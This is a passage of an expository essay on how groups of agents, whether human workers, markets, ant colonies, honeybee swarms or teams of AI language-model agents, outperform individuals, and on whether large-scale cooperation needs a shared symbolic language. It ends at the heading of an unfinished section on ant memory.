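# How Groups of Agents Solve Problems That No Single Agent Can, and What a Shared Language Contributes

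## Two claims about cooperation and language

Cooperation is several agents working together towards a goal. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts towards a goal, such as a person, an ant or a computer program. Economists have studied cooperation in factories and markets, biologists in insect colonies and human societies, and computer scientists in networks of machines. More recently, researchers have built groups of AI programs that exchange messages and divide up a task, and some of these researchers expect such groups to achieve what no single program could.

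Two claims recur in this work, and writers often make them together. The group claim is that a group can solve tasks that none of its members could solve alone. The language claim is that large-scale cooperation needs a shared symbolic language, which is a system of signs that have meaning by convention and that users can combine into new messages. Either claim could hold without the other. A group that outdid its members while communicating only by scent or touch would support the group claim and count against the language claim. A large group might also be unable to function without language and still achieve nothing that a patient individual could not.

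### The claims for AI and for human beings

Elliot C. Smith makes both claims about AI in the essay *Collaborative AI as a path to AGI*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can achieve goals across a wide range of tasks.) Smith imagines bringing a dozen people from the year 1800 to the present. Once they had caught up on modern education, they would be about as intelligent as a dozen people today, yet the modern world produces far more than theirs did. By analogy, billions of simple AIs, perhaps with deliberately limited hardware, could outpace human civilisation if they learned to collaborate and to build up common tools and resources. Smith says they would need shared languages and a store of information that members can read and write. The members need not all use the same language, as long as some link connects them all.

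The essay is a thought experiment and doesn't test its claims. Its opening comparison makes the group claim plausible, since output can rise enormously while individual ability stays about the same. It supports the language claim less, because people in 1800 already had language, so language alone can't explain the difference between their output and ours.

Evolutionary biology offers support for the language claim in humans. *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (Maynard Smith and Szathmáry, 1995) lists the largest changes in how living things organise and pass on information, including the origin of life, the first complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled plants, animal societies and human language. Szathmáry's revised list, in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (2015), keeps human societies with language as the last entry, because a language with syntax can express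 a practically unlimited number of messages, while a rudimentary system of inheritance can pass on only a few types of thing. People can therefore build on what others have worked out and negotiate who does what, even with unrelated strangers.

Szathmáry gives social insects a separate row in his table, with animal signalling and social learning as their means of passing on information. His table therefore includes large-scale cooperation without language, and he treats only negotiated cooperation as requiring language.

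Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2016), in *How institutions shaped the last major evolutionary transition to large-scale human societies*, describe institutions as a link between language and large societies. People use language to set up institutions, which are rules that they negotiate and then enforce. In medieval Europe, for instance, a merchant could pay to register a cheating partner with a judge or to look up a stranger's record before a deal. The judge had no power to collect a fine, but a trader who wanted future business paid it anyway. It is hard to see how such a system could work without a way to refer to absent people and past events. Powers and colleagues also cite experiments in which people whose own interest conflicted with the group's did better when they could talk. These experiments are good evidence that talking helps, but weaker evidence that a large society needs it.

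Their chronology also counts against the stronger claim that language was enough to produce large societies. They date the origin of modern-like language to either less than 100,000 or around 500,000 years ago, find the older date more plausible, and treat farming and states as later transitions. On either date, people had language long before they had large societies, so language was at most a requirement for them.

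Biologists have disputed whether language belongs on the list of major transitions. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* recounts the objection that the other transitions fuse free-living things into a larger individual, as when single cells became bodies, while human societies do not. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, similarly argues that societies do not typically reproduce as wholes, so natural selection cannot shape them in the way it shapes organisms. This objection does little to weaken the claim about language, since people can cooperate without merging into one organism. A more serious weakness is that the biology offers a single case. Humans are the only species on the list with language, and Szathmáry favours a scenario in which the first words and wider cooperation evolved together. Nobody can tell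 from one lineage in which both appeared together which of them needed the other.

### What "beyond a single agent" can mean

The group claim is vague until one says why the single agent fails, and there are three quite different reasons.

A single agent may be unable to solve a problem because it involves too much work for the time available. One person could copy out an encyclopedia by hand, given enough years, but a publisher with a deadline needs many copyists. A problem may also require more knowledge than one person has. Powers and colleagues observe that individuals in large societies often lack the full knowledge behind any single piece of technology. Extra time helps only if the person can learn and retain everything they are missing.

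The remaining possibility is that one agent could not do the task even with unlimited time and memory. Few tasks are like this, though one agent cannot be in two places at once or independently check its own work. But a single agent with unlimited time and memory could work out anything that a group works out by passing messages, because it could play each member in turn. So when a problem requires only thought, the claim that a group can solve it and no single agent can is nearly always about limits of time and memory. These limits matter in practice, since no one lives long enough to finish a job that takes ten thousand years.

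A fair test also has to separate the effect of cooperation from the effect of extra computing power. Ten AI programs that beat one program may have won only because they used ten times the computing power. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes the ratio Γ = Φ_M/Φ_S, where Φ_M is the performance of the group and Φ_S is the best performance of a single agent with the same total resources. A value above 1 means that cooperation improved performance. This standard is demanding, and it can miss a benefit that users care about. If Φ measures only the quality of the answer, a group with Γ = 1 may still deliver an equally good answer in a tenth of the time. Fan and colleagues let the choice of measure depend on the task.

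### Four ways in which a group gains

The simplest gain comes from parallel work, in which several agents, which can be identical, do different parts of a job at once. In specialisation, the agents have different skills or knowledge, so each has to master only part of what the job requires.

A group can also pool judgements by having every member answer the same question and combining the answers. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for this in 1785. Suppose that each member is right 60 percent of the time and that their errors are independent. A majority vote among three members is then right about 65 percent of the time, among eleven about 75 percent, and among 101 about 98 percent. This gain depends on independence, because 101 members who all make the same mistakes are no more accurate than one. That is an obvious worry for copies of the same AI program, which may share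 mistakes.

The last gain is accumulation over time: later members start from what earlier ones left behind. Smith's visitors from 1800 illustrate this one.

These gains require different kinds of communication. Reapers who each take a strip of a field hardly need to talk, and a vote only requires counting. Specialists have to hand over their results in a form that others can use, and accumulation requires a record, a teacher or at least a durable example. The claim about language might therefore hold for some gains but not others.

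### How AI agents work

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The context window is the number of tokens the model can take into account at once, so a document outside it has no effect on what the model writes next.

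An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a calculation. Ordinary software carries out the command, adds the result to the model's context window and calls the model again, until the job ends. A group of AI agents is several such loops. They often use the same model, in which case the agents may differ only in the text in their context windows. Agents pass findings to each other through messages or shared files, usually in words.

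An AI agent's context window is its closest equivalent to the "one head" that cannot hold all the knowledge. Ten agents can together take in ten times as much text as one, although no single agent sees all of it at once.

### Why more members do not help without limit

If every member of a group of n agents may have to talk to every other, there are n(n−1)/2 communication channels, because each agent can pair with n−1 others and n(n−1) counts every pair twice. Ten agents have 45 channels and a hundred have 4,950.

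Frederick Brooks's famous argument about software projects in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) builds on this count. Workers and months are interchangeable, he wrote, only when people can divide a task without communicating, as in reaping wheat. At the other extreme, bearing a child takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. Programming lies between the two, and new members also need training. In Brooks's example, three people have four months to do a job estimated at twelve person-months, but the first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. The manager then adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so only two people work on the job that month. At least seven person-months of work then remain, and five people have one month to do it. Brooks concluded that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later,"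 a rule now known as Brooks's law, which he himself called an outrageous oversimplification.

Organisation can reduce the time agents spend communicating. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training AI agents through collective rewards, assumes that each channel takes a fraction c of an agent's time. In a fully connected group, each agent has 1 − c(n−1) of its time left for work. In a reporting tree, where agents talk only to those directly above and below them, the average is 1 − 2c(n−1)/n, because a tree has n−1 channels with two ends each. If c is one percent, a fully connected group of 100 has one percent of its time left for work, which is less in total than a group of two has, while the tree keeps about 98 percent. But a tree suits only work in which most parts do not have to fit directly with most others.

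A second limit would remain even if talk were free. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, described it in 1967 for computers with several processors. Let p be the share of a job that agents can divide evenly among themselves; the rest has to happen in sequence. The speed-up from n agents is then

1/((1−p) + p/n).

In a ten-hour job with p = 0.9, nine hours of the work can be divided among agents and one hour cannot. Ten agents finish in 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 hours, which is 5.3 times as fast as one agent. A hundred agents need 1.09 hours. The job always takes at least the one indivisible hour, so the speed-up never exceeds 10.

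| Agents | Channels if all talk to all | Speed-up, p = 0.9 | Speed-up, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 45 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 9.2 | 1.98 |
| no limit | no limit | 10 | 2 |

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested Amdahl's formula on teams of one to five AI agents working through programming jobs of twenty subtasks each. Eighteen subtasks were independent in the most divisible version, while sixteen depended on one another in the least divisible. The divisible jobs gained most from extra agents, as the formula predicts. The median speed-up over all runs was 1.36 when the subtasks were assigned in advance. It was 0.88 when the agents chose their own, so the typical team was slower than one agent working alone. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote teammates'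 work and started on subtasks whose prerequisites did not exist yet. The median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 when the subtasks were assigned. However, self-organised teams lost less time waiting for a slow member.

These were small teams of identical agents on jobs with a known structure, so the exact figures won't carry over to other settings. But the agents still interfered with each other's work, even though they could all write to each other in fluent natural language. A shared language is therefore not enough for good cooperation, even among five agents.

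Natural language may even be part of what slows teams of agents down. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) argues that teams of AI agents must always fall short of Amdahl's bound, partly because natural language is more ambiguous than the exact protocols that link ordinary computers. "Always" looks too strong, given the results for the most divisible jobs in the experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues. Teams built on two of the three models fell clearly below the bound on those jobs, but the shortfall for teams built on the third, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was not statistically significant.

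Amdahl's formula also assumes a job of fixed size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the formula to AI agents that wait on human judgement, cites John Gustafson's (1988) counterpoint that a larger group can take on a larger job. If ten agents spend a tenth of their time on work they cannot divide and the rest on parallel work, they do 0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 times as much as one agent would in the same time. Whether a group runs into diminishing returns therefore depends partly on whether there is more divisible work for it to do.

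### A scale of shared representations

Agents can share several things short of a full language. A shared representation is any form of information that several agents can write and read with the same effect.

| Form | Example | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Physical trace | A worn path; the scent trail of an ant | That something happened here, and how often or how recently |
| Fixed signal | An alarm call; a traffic light | One message out of a small set |
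| Price | The price of wheat | A single number that sums up supply and demand |
| Natural language | English | Almost anything, including absent things, plans and rules, with some ambiguity |
| Formal language | A programming language; Lean, a language for mathematical proofs | Whatever its exact rules can express, in a form that a machine can check |
| Internal state | The lists of numbers, or vectors, that a neural network computes between input and output | Whatever the network has computed, for a receiver that can use those numbers |

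Only the middle rows of this table use symbols, which get their meaning from convention. A worn path is not a symbol, because its meaning comes from its physical cause. A red light is a symbol, because drivers could have agreed on blue, and so are the numerals in a price. But nobody can combine red lights or prices into a new message and expect others to understand it. Natural and formal languages are compositional, which means that the meaning of the whole follows from the parts and their order, so a reader can understand a new sentence at first sight. The language claim concerns these two kinds of language. Internal states are not symbols, because no convention fixes what their numbers mean, though some AI agents already exchange vectors in place of words.

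A case of large, flexible cooperation without symbols would count against the language claim. "Large" has to mean more members than could keep track of one another personally. "Flexible" has to mean that the members can divide up a task for which neither evolution nor a designer prepared them. An ant colony is easily large enough, but how flexible it is remains disputed. The preparations must also be free of symbols. If engineers wrote the plan in English and the division of labour in code, they used language to do part of the coordinating before the agents began, even if the agents then exchanged only vectors. A market in which traders saw only prices would be a partial counterexample, provided that the traders did not also depend on contracts, laws and conversation. It would show that large-scale cooperation can rely on symbols too simple to form a language.

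## The pin factory and the market: dividing work among people

Economists' standard example of the division of labour is a workshop that made pins. Adam Smith (1776), in *Of the Division of Labor*, the opening chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, described how the trade split pin-making into about eighteen operations. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, a third cut it, and others pointed it, made the heads, attached them and whitened the pins. Smith had seen a poorly equipped workshop where ten men made about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. He thought that an untrained man working alone could not make twenty pins in a day, and perhaps not even one.

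The ratio of 240 to 1 overstates the gain from dividing the work, because the lone worker lacks training as well as colleagues. Smith's figures for nails allow a fairer comparison. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make two or three hundred bad ones in a day, and one who made them occasionally could make 800 to 1,000. Boys who had never done any other work made more than 2,300 each. So even compared with someone who already knew the job, full-time nail-makers produced about two and a half times as much.

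One person could have learned all eighteen operations, so the pin workshop shows that a group can produce more, but not that it can do something beyond any of its members. Smith's other example, a labourer's woollen coat, is better evidence of the latter, because no one could master all the trades involved in a lifetime. The coat took the work of shepherds, dyers and weavers, the sailors who brought the dyes, the shipbuilders who built their ships, and the miners and smiths whose work went into the shears that clipped the wool.

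### Four reasons why divided work produces more

Smith gave three reasons for the gain. Workers who repeat one operation become more dexterous. They also save the time lost in switching jobs. A country weaver, for example, loses time walking from his loom to his field and dawdling before he starts again. And people who concentrate on one operation tend to invent machines for it. Smith's example was a boy who had to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine. He tied a string from the valve to another part of the machine so that the valve would work without him and he could go off to play.

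In the 1830s the mathematician Charles Babbage, in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, added a fourth reason: an employer who divides the work can buy exactly the amount of skill each step needs. Wages in the pin trade ran from 4½ to 72 pence a day. By his figures, the labour in a pound of pins cost about 13 pence. If the best-paid man had done every step himself, equally fast, it would have cost about 46 pence.

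Babbage applied his argument to mental work too. After the Revolution, the French government put Gaspard de Prony in charge of producing a vast set of mathematical tables. He realised that he would not live long enough to finish them, even with three or four able colleagues. He came across Smith's chapter in a bookshop and decided to manufacture logarithms like pins. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight others turned these into numerical instructions and checked the results, and sixty to eighty people only added and subtracted. Nine-tenths of this last group knew no other arithmetic, yet they usually made fewer mistakes than those who did. The whole team filled seventeen large volumes with tables that most of its members could not have understood.

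These reasons apply unevenly to identical AI agents, and dexterity is the weakest. Running a language model does not change the numbers inside it, so an agent that has done an operation ten thousand times is no better at it than a fresh copy. An agent can improve if someone retrains its model or it keeps notes for later runs, but then it is no longer identical to the others. Babbage's saving also disappears, because every copy costs the same to run. It returns when a group uses cheap models for routine steps and expensive ones for hard steps.

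Dividing work still saves switching time when the workers are AI agents, because an agent that changes jobs has to read new files, and leftovers from the old job take up room in its context window. It can also lead to new tools, since an agent can write a program that automates its step. But every other copy can use that program immediately, so the group doesn't need a permanent specialist. Identical agents benefit from dividing a job mainly because they can work at the same time and each can keep material it doesn't need out of its context window.

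### What a price communicates

The owner of a pin workshop could watch all ten workers, but nobody oversees everyone who contributes to a woollen coat. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that prices coordinate their work better than any central planner could. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and short-lived, such as which machine is idle or which ship is half empty. A planner would have to collect this knowledge as statistics, which lump together things whose differences may matter for the decision.

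His example was tin. Suppose a mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. The few people who know about it start to compete for the remaining supply, and the price rises. Other users see only that tin has become more expensive, and the cause makes no difference to them. Some use less and others turn to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, so the adjustment spreads to the substitutes for the substitutes. Tens of thousands of people end up using tin more sparingly, although perhaps only a handful know why and nobody has ordered them to.

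Hayek's tin example is a thought experiment, without data from a real tin market, and he conceded that real adjustments are never perfect. The mechanism is still persuasive because it requires so little of each participant.

A price conveys only how much of other things a buyer has to give up to get one more unit. It leaves out why the good is scarce and how long the scarcity is likely to last. Tin might cost the same today whether a strike at the mine will end on Friday or the mine is exhausted. A manufacturer planning this week's production can ignore the difference, but one considering building a factory for aluminium cans has to read the news or look at the price of tin for later delivery. Prices also leave out harm to people outside the deal, such as those who live downwind of a smelter.

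A price is a shared representation because every trader can read and quote it, and Hayek called it "a kind of symbol". But prices are not a language, because combining them only produces another sum of money, as when an engineer adds up the prices of a machine's parts to get its cost.

### What a market needs besides prices

Two people who can see each other's goods can barter by pointing. Trade in tin is harder, because the metal may be on another continent and the seller may be a stranger. Buyer and seller can't use a quoted price until they agree on the weight, purity, currency, and date and place of delivery. Someone also has to check these things and deal with sellers who cheat. Obadia (2026), in a programme document for the British research agency ARIA, lists finding the right partner, negotiating terms and enforcing agreements among the basic costs of coordination. Traders can't do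 any of these things with the price alone. The medieval merchants who looked up a stranger's record before a deal needed language to do it.

Hayek acknowledged part of this in an aside, writing that when quoted prices become rigid, much of the adjustment happens through the other terms of the contract. His example therefore shows that once people have language, law and standard measures, a price can coordinate far more of them than could ever talk to one another. It doesn't show that they could cooperate on that scale without language. The example is still a problem for a strong version of the language claim, because most of the adjustment to a tin shortage happens without anyone discussing the shortage.

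Hayek also thought that people could develop their present division of labour only because they had stumbled on the price system. Without it, he suggested, they might have built something like the "state" of the termites. As with language, we have only one case in human history by which to judge this claim.

### How far to divide the work

Smith believed that the size of the market was the main limit on specialisation, since a village buys too few pins to keep one worker sharpening them full time. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argued that the cost of coordinating specialists and the amount of general knowledge available usually limit it more. They used Smith's own example, noting that England had several pin factories even though pins were cheap to ship. If only the size of the market limited specialisation, the factories should have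 merged and divided the work further. Becker and Murphy suggest that the cost of combining them was greater than the gain, though they admit that the factories may have made different qualities of pin or served separate local markets.

In their model, all workers start out identical. A team of n workers shares the tasks equally, so each has n times as long for every task as a person working alone, and can spend part of that time getting better at it. Coordination costs rise with n as well. Workers have more reason to shirk when each gets a smaller share of the output, and a specialist whom everyone depends on can demand a larger share. Messages also go astray more often, and the growing number of communication channels is one reason for that. Net output per worker is

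y = a·n^θ − k·n^β, with a = A·H^γ.

Here H is general knowledge, A is the level of technology, and γ is how strongly knowledge raises output. The exponent θ measures the gain from specialising, while k and β set the size of the coordination cost and how fast it grows. If β is larger than θ, adding workers pays until the extra gain equals the extra cost, that is, until θ·a·n^(θ−1) = β·k·n^(β−1). The best team size is therefore

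n* = (θa/βk)^(1/(β−θ)).

Take θ = ½ and β = 1, so that y = a√n − kn. The units in the table are arbitrary.

| Team size | Net output per worker, a = 10, k = 1 | More knowledge: a = 12, k = 1 | Cheaper coordination: a = 10, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 11 | 9.5 |
| 9 | 21 | 27 | 25.5 |
| 25 | **25** | 35 | 37.5 |
| 36 | 24 | **36** | 42 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | **50** |

In the base case, a team of 25 does best, and in a team of 100 the cost of coordination cancels out all the gains. The size of the market matters only if fewer than 25 workers are available. Raising *a* by a fifth increases the best team size to 36, because knowledge makes specialised training more productive. Halving the cost of coordination instead increases the best size to 100. Becker and Murphy read Hayek in these terms, as saying that working markets lower the cost of coordinating specialists, which lets people specialise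 more.

One of the article's examples is paediatrics. Even in a large city, most paediatricians do not specialise in a single childhood disease, although they would learn more about it if they did. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists to find out. But growing medical knowledge has encouraged specialisation. Probably no more than 15 percent of doctors in the nineteenth century were specialists, compared with over 75 percent of American doctors by the time of the article.

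Becker and Murphy show that coordination costs can limit specialisation before market size does. They are less convincing on how often this happens, because they never measure coordination costs separately from the specialisation those costs are meant to explain. They accept that either market size or coordination costs could explain many of their examples. Cities, for instance, have larger markets and also make it easier for specialists to work together.

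The model implies that identical AI agents that cannot learn have the highest output per agent when they work alone. For them θ is zero, because concentrating on one task makes them no better at it. They may still finish sooner by working in parallel, but each produces less than it would alone. To gain from specialisation, they need some way to become different from one another.

### A market of AI agents

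Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, tried to achieve this with a market. Their agents all run the same language model, which never changes, but they have different prompts, the written instructions that the model reads before it acts. One prompt describes when the agent should wake up and another what it should do. Each agent also has a fixed bid and a balance of virtual money.

The idea is older than language models. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) traces it to John Holland's "bucket brigade", in which simple rules bid for the right to post messages on a shared board, and to Eric Baum's later "Hayek machine", which enforced strict property rights.

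In *Economy of Minds*, work on a task goes as follows:

1. Every agent reads the current state of the task and checks whether its wake-up condition holds.
2. Among the agents whose condition holds, the one with the highest bid wins and takes one action, such as writing the next step of a calculation.
3. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it. The first winner of a task pays the system instead.
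4. These steps repeat until the task ends, and the last agent to act collects any reward for the outcome.

Suppose a planner bids 3, an executor 5 and a verifier 6, they act in this order, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 3 and receives 5, the executor pays 5 and receives 6, and the verifier pays 6 and receives 10. All three make a profit, although only the verifier collects the reward. If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses 6 and the others still profit. But a verifier that keeps losing goes bankrupt, and then the executor has no one to pay it for bad work. Over many tasks, gains and losses travel back along the chain without anyone having to judge each agent's contribution.

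Between tasks the agents pay rent, and the system deletes any that have run out of money. It replaces them with variants of the richest agents and corrected versions of failed ones, using a language model to rewrite the prompts. When a new agent first becomes active, it bids slightly more than the highest competing bid, which guarantees it one trial. Its bid then stays fixed. During the final tests, the population is frozen and no money changes hands.

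The agents in *Economy of Minds* decide only whether to wake up. A rule sets their bids, so they never estimate what their own work is worth. John (2026), in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an account from Harvard's Kempner Institute, instead describes them as bidding according to how well suited they are. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model choose the bids, but the fixed rule worked better. They prove that surviving bids approach the true value of acting, because agents that bid too much go bankrupt and newcomers outbid those that bid too little. The proof assumes that payoffs stay stable over time, a strong assumption when the other agents keep changing. *MarketBench* (2026) requires agents in a literal market to price their own expected success and cost. By that stricter standard, *Economy of Minds* only borrows some features of a market.

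Qi and colleagues deliberately limited the agents. In mathematics, each agent could write only 64 to 256 tokens at a time, and in financial research, each could use only one tool. Most of the comparison systems had no such limits.

| Task | Market of agents, after training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, correct answers | 57.0% in the best run, 43.9% on average | 51.9% for a single agent |
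| Financial research on company filings | 60% | 45% for a single agent, 50% for agents that debate |
| Open-ended science questions | 20% at best, 8.5% on average | 5% at best, 1.8% on average for unrestricted agents that share experience |
| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for a single agent, 80.2 for a conventional search program |
| Cost of moving data between cloud services (lower is better) | 657 at best, 673 on average | 930 for a program-evolving coding agent |

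The mathematics figures are for the model Llama-3.1-8B. The market improved a great deal with training, from a starting score of 15.9 percent. But its lead over the single agent comes from comparing the market's best run with the single agent's published score. On average the market did worse. The finance and science tests had only 20 questions each, so the lead over debating agents in finance is two questions. The chip-design result is more reliable, because it covers 24 design problems and the single agent used the same model, though the market won by only about 9 percent.

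It is also unclear how much the bidding contributes. When Qi and colleagues removed the auction in the finance task, average accuracy fell from 52.5 to 48.0 percent, a difference of less than one question. It fell to 33.5 percent when they stopped copying rich agents, and to 26.0 percent when they stopped correcting failed ones. Most of the gain seems to come from rewriting the prompts. The payments may still matter indirectly, since they determine which agents become rich enough to copy.

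There is some evidence that specialisation itself helped. When the researchers added a generalist with access to every finance tool, its descendants multiplied briefly and then dwindled to a single agent, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the generalist's prompt, which filled up with instructions for many jobs. In the science task, however, the division of labour shrank. One line of executors gradually took over the checks that separate verifiers had done, and later solutions needed fewer handovers. Becker and Murphy's trade-off would predict both outcomes, depending on whether the benefit of a separate specialist outweighs the effort of coordinating with it.

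None of these comparisons gave the market and the single agent equal computing power, so it is still unknown whether the market would pass the test that Fan and colleagues propose. According to John, the researchers plan to run comparisons with equal computing power and have so far tried only societies of 10 to 17 agents.

Qi and colleagues emphasise that the agents need no prescribed communication protocol, but they still need language. People wrote the original roles in English. The bids determine only which agent acts next, and that agent reads the text that earlier agents have left before adding its own.

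## Ant colonies: cooperation without symbols

Social insects are the strongest evidence that large-scale cooperation doesn't need a shared language. A colony of leafcutter ants can have several million workers. Some cut leaves, some carry them home, and others use them to grow the fungus the colony eats. No ant is in charge, and no ant could keep track of more than a tiny fraction of the others.

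Ants can do without much of what people use language for. Workers in a colony are usually close relatives, and in the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) the physicist Ofer Feinerman describes the colony as a family of sisters with common interests. They don't have to negotiate terms with strangers, but they still have to settle who does what and where.

### Work that prompts more work

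In 1959, after watching termites rebuild their nests, the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word stigmergy for coordination through traces left in a shared environment. A termite puts down a pellet of soil mixed with saliva, and the pellet makes other termites more likely to add theirs in the same place. The heaps grow into pillars, and neighbouring pillars join into arches. No termite needs a plan of the nest or a message from another termite, because the unfinished structure prompts the next step. AI agents that coordinate through shared files do something similar, except that the files usually contain language.

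An ant that has found food lays a trail of pheromone, a chemical that other ants of her species respond to, and the ants that follow the trail add to it. Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, count such trails as external memory. The trail marks the route on the ground, so an ant can follow it without having learned it.

### How a scent trail settles on one path

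A trail can also make a choice that no ant makes. Deneubourg, Aron and Goss (1990), in *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the argentine ant*, let ants cross a bridge that split into two branches of equal length. At first the ants used both branches about equally. After a while nearly all of them used the same one, and which one it was varied from trial to trial. A simple rule reproduces this:

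P(A) = (k+A)^n / ((k+A)^n + (k+B)^n)

P(A) is the probability that the next ant takes branch A. A and B are the numbers of ants that have already crossed each branch, which serve as a measure of the amount of scent. The larger k is, the more scent it takes before the ants' choices differ much from chance, and n sets how strongly the ants favour the branch with more scent. Values of about 20 for k and 2 for n matched the traffic well.

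Suppose that 30 ants have crossed A and 10 have crossed B. The next ant then takes A with probability 50²/(50² + 30²) = 2,500/3,400, or about 74 percent. She adds her own scent, which makes A slightly more attractive to the ant after her. If later ants divide exactly as the formula predicts, the lead grows like this:

| Ants so far | On A | On B | Chance that the next ant takes A |
|---|---|---|---|
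| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 74% |
| 100 | 78 | 22 | 84% |
| 400 | 357 | 43 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 99.5% |

The lead grows because n is greater than 1. With n = 1, a lead of 30 to 10 would give A a 62.5 percent chance, and that chance would stay the same on average. Random choices matter most at the start. After a single crossing, the next ant is only 52 percent likely to take the same branch, so a few ants that happen to turn left can determine which branch the whole colony uses.

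Deneubourg and colleagues chose k and n to fit the traffic on the bridge, without measuring how individual ants respond to scent. Biologists later took those measurements and found that a different response curve also explained how Argentine ants find the shorter of two paths. The feedback is therefore better established than the exact formula.

*Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron and Deneubourg, 1989) had already tested branches of different lengths. When one branch was twice as long as the other, the colony chose the shorter one in most trials, although no ant had compared the two. Ants that happened to take the short branch got to the food and back sooner, so scent built up there first.

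The same feedback can keep a colony on a longer path. When Goss and colleagues opened the short branch only after a trail had formed on the long one, most of the ants kept to the long one. The formula predicts this result, since an old branch with 100 crossings gets about 97 percent of the traffic when the new branch has none. Some species depend less on scent. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) found that the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, selects shorter paths mainly because some ants turn round partway. These ants use their own information, which gives the colony some protection against a bad trail.

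### How honeybees choose a nest

Honeybees come closer than ants to using symbols. When a colony outgrows its hive, the old queen leaves with around ten thousand workers. They hang from a branch in a cluster while a few hundred scouts look for a new home, usually a hollow tree. The biologist Thomas Seeley spent decades studying how swarms choose a home and described it in *Honeybee Democracy* (2010).

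A scout that has found a good hollow returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance. She runs in a straight line while shaking her body, circles back and repeats the run. The angle between her run and the vertical matches the angle between the site and the sun, and the run lasts roughly a second longer for each extra kilometre to the site. She repeats the run more often for a better site. Other scouts follow her dance, inspect the site themselves and may then dance for it too. Each scout dances less after every return trip, so support for a mediocre site fades unless new scouts keep joining.

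Scouts make the decision at the sites. Once about 20 to 30 of them are at one site at the same time, they return to the swarm and make a piping sound, which prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. Seeley calls this number a quorum. No bee has to compare the support for every site, and the swarm can start preparing to leave while a few scouts are still dancing for other sites. A scout can contribute after seeing only one site. To test the process, Seeley and Susannah Buhrman offered swarms one good nest box and four mediocre ones on an island with few natural nest sites. The swarms chose the good box in four of five trials.

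The dance refers to a place that may be kilometres away and out of sight, which no scent trail does. It has a little of the structure of a language, because direction and distance combine freely, so a bee can follow a dance for a site that no bee has danced for before. But the angle of the run matches the angle of the flight, so the meaning depends at least partly on resemblance, not only on convention.

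The dance also covers very few topics. Karl von Frisch, the Austrian zoologist who decoded it, once put a hive at the foot of a radio tower and food at the top. The bees that found the food returned and danced, but their nestmates searched the ground nearby, because no dance means "up". A scout cannot convey that a hollow is dry now but floods in spring. But a direction, a distance and a degree of enthusiasm are enough for choosing among nest sites.

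### Ants and people at the same puzzle

A single ant and a colony usually face different problems, so it is hard to tell whether the colony is cleverer. But both can try to move a bulky load through a gap, and so can people. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) had ants and people move a T-shaped object through three chambers connected by two narrow slits. The T fits through only after an indirect sequence of turns, and the obvious first move, pushing its long end into the first slit, leads to a dead end.

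The researchers built the puzzle in several sizes with the same proportions. Longhorn crazy ants, about three millimetres long, worked alone or in groups of about 7 or 80. Their T smelled of food and their nest lay beyond the second slit, so they tried to carry the T home. People worked alone, in groups of six to nine, or in a group of 26. They held the T by handles that measured how hard each person pulled.

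Some groups of people could talk freely. Others were told not to speak or gesture, and wore surgical masks and sunglasses to hide their faces. People in these groups could influence each other only by pulling, much like the ants, whose scent marks were practically useless in this puzzle.

Marco Giancotti, in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, read approximate success rates off the charts:

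| Who tried | Success |
|---|---|
| One ant | Very few ever solved it |
| About 7 ants | About half eventually solved it |
| About 80 ants | All eventually solved it |
| One person | About 60% within 13 attempts |
| A group of people, silent | About 17% within 13 attempts |
| A group of people, talking | About 75% within 13 attempts |

Larger groups of ants did much better than single ants, while silent groups of people did significantly worse than single people. Groups of people who talked did marginally better than individuals. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, these talking groups performed about as well as their average member and worse than their best.

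On average, people beat ants, and only the best ant groups did better than the worst human groups. The tagline of Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants*, that a group of ants beats a group of humans, is therefore misleading. Strikingly, larger groups of ants did better than smaller ones, while larger groups of people who could not talk did worse.

### How a group of ants remembers

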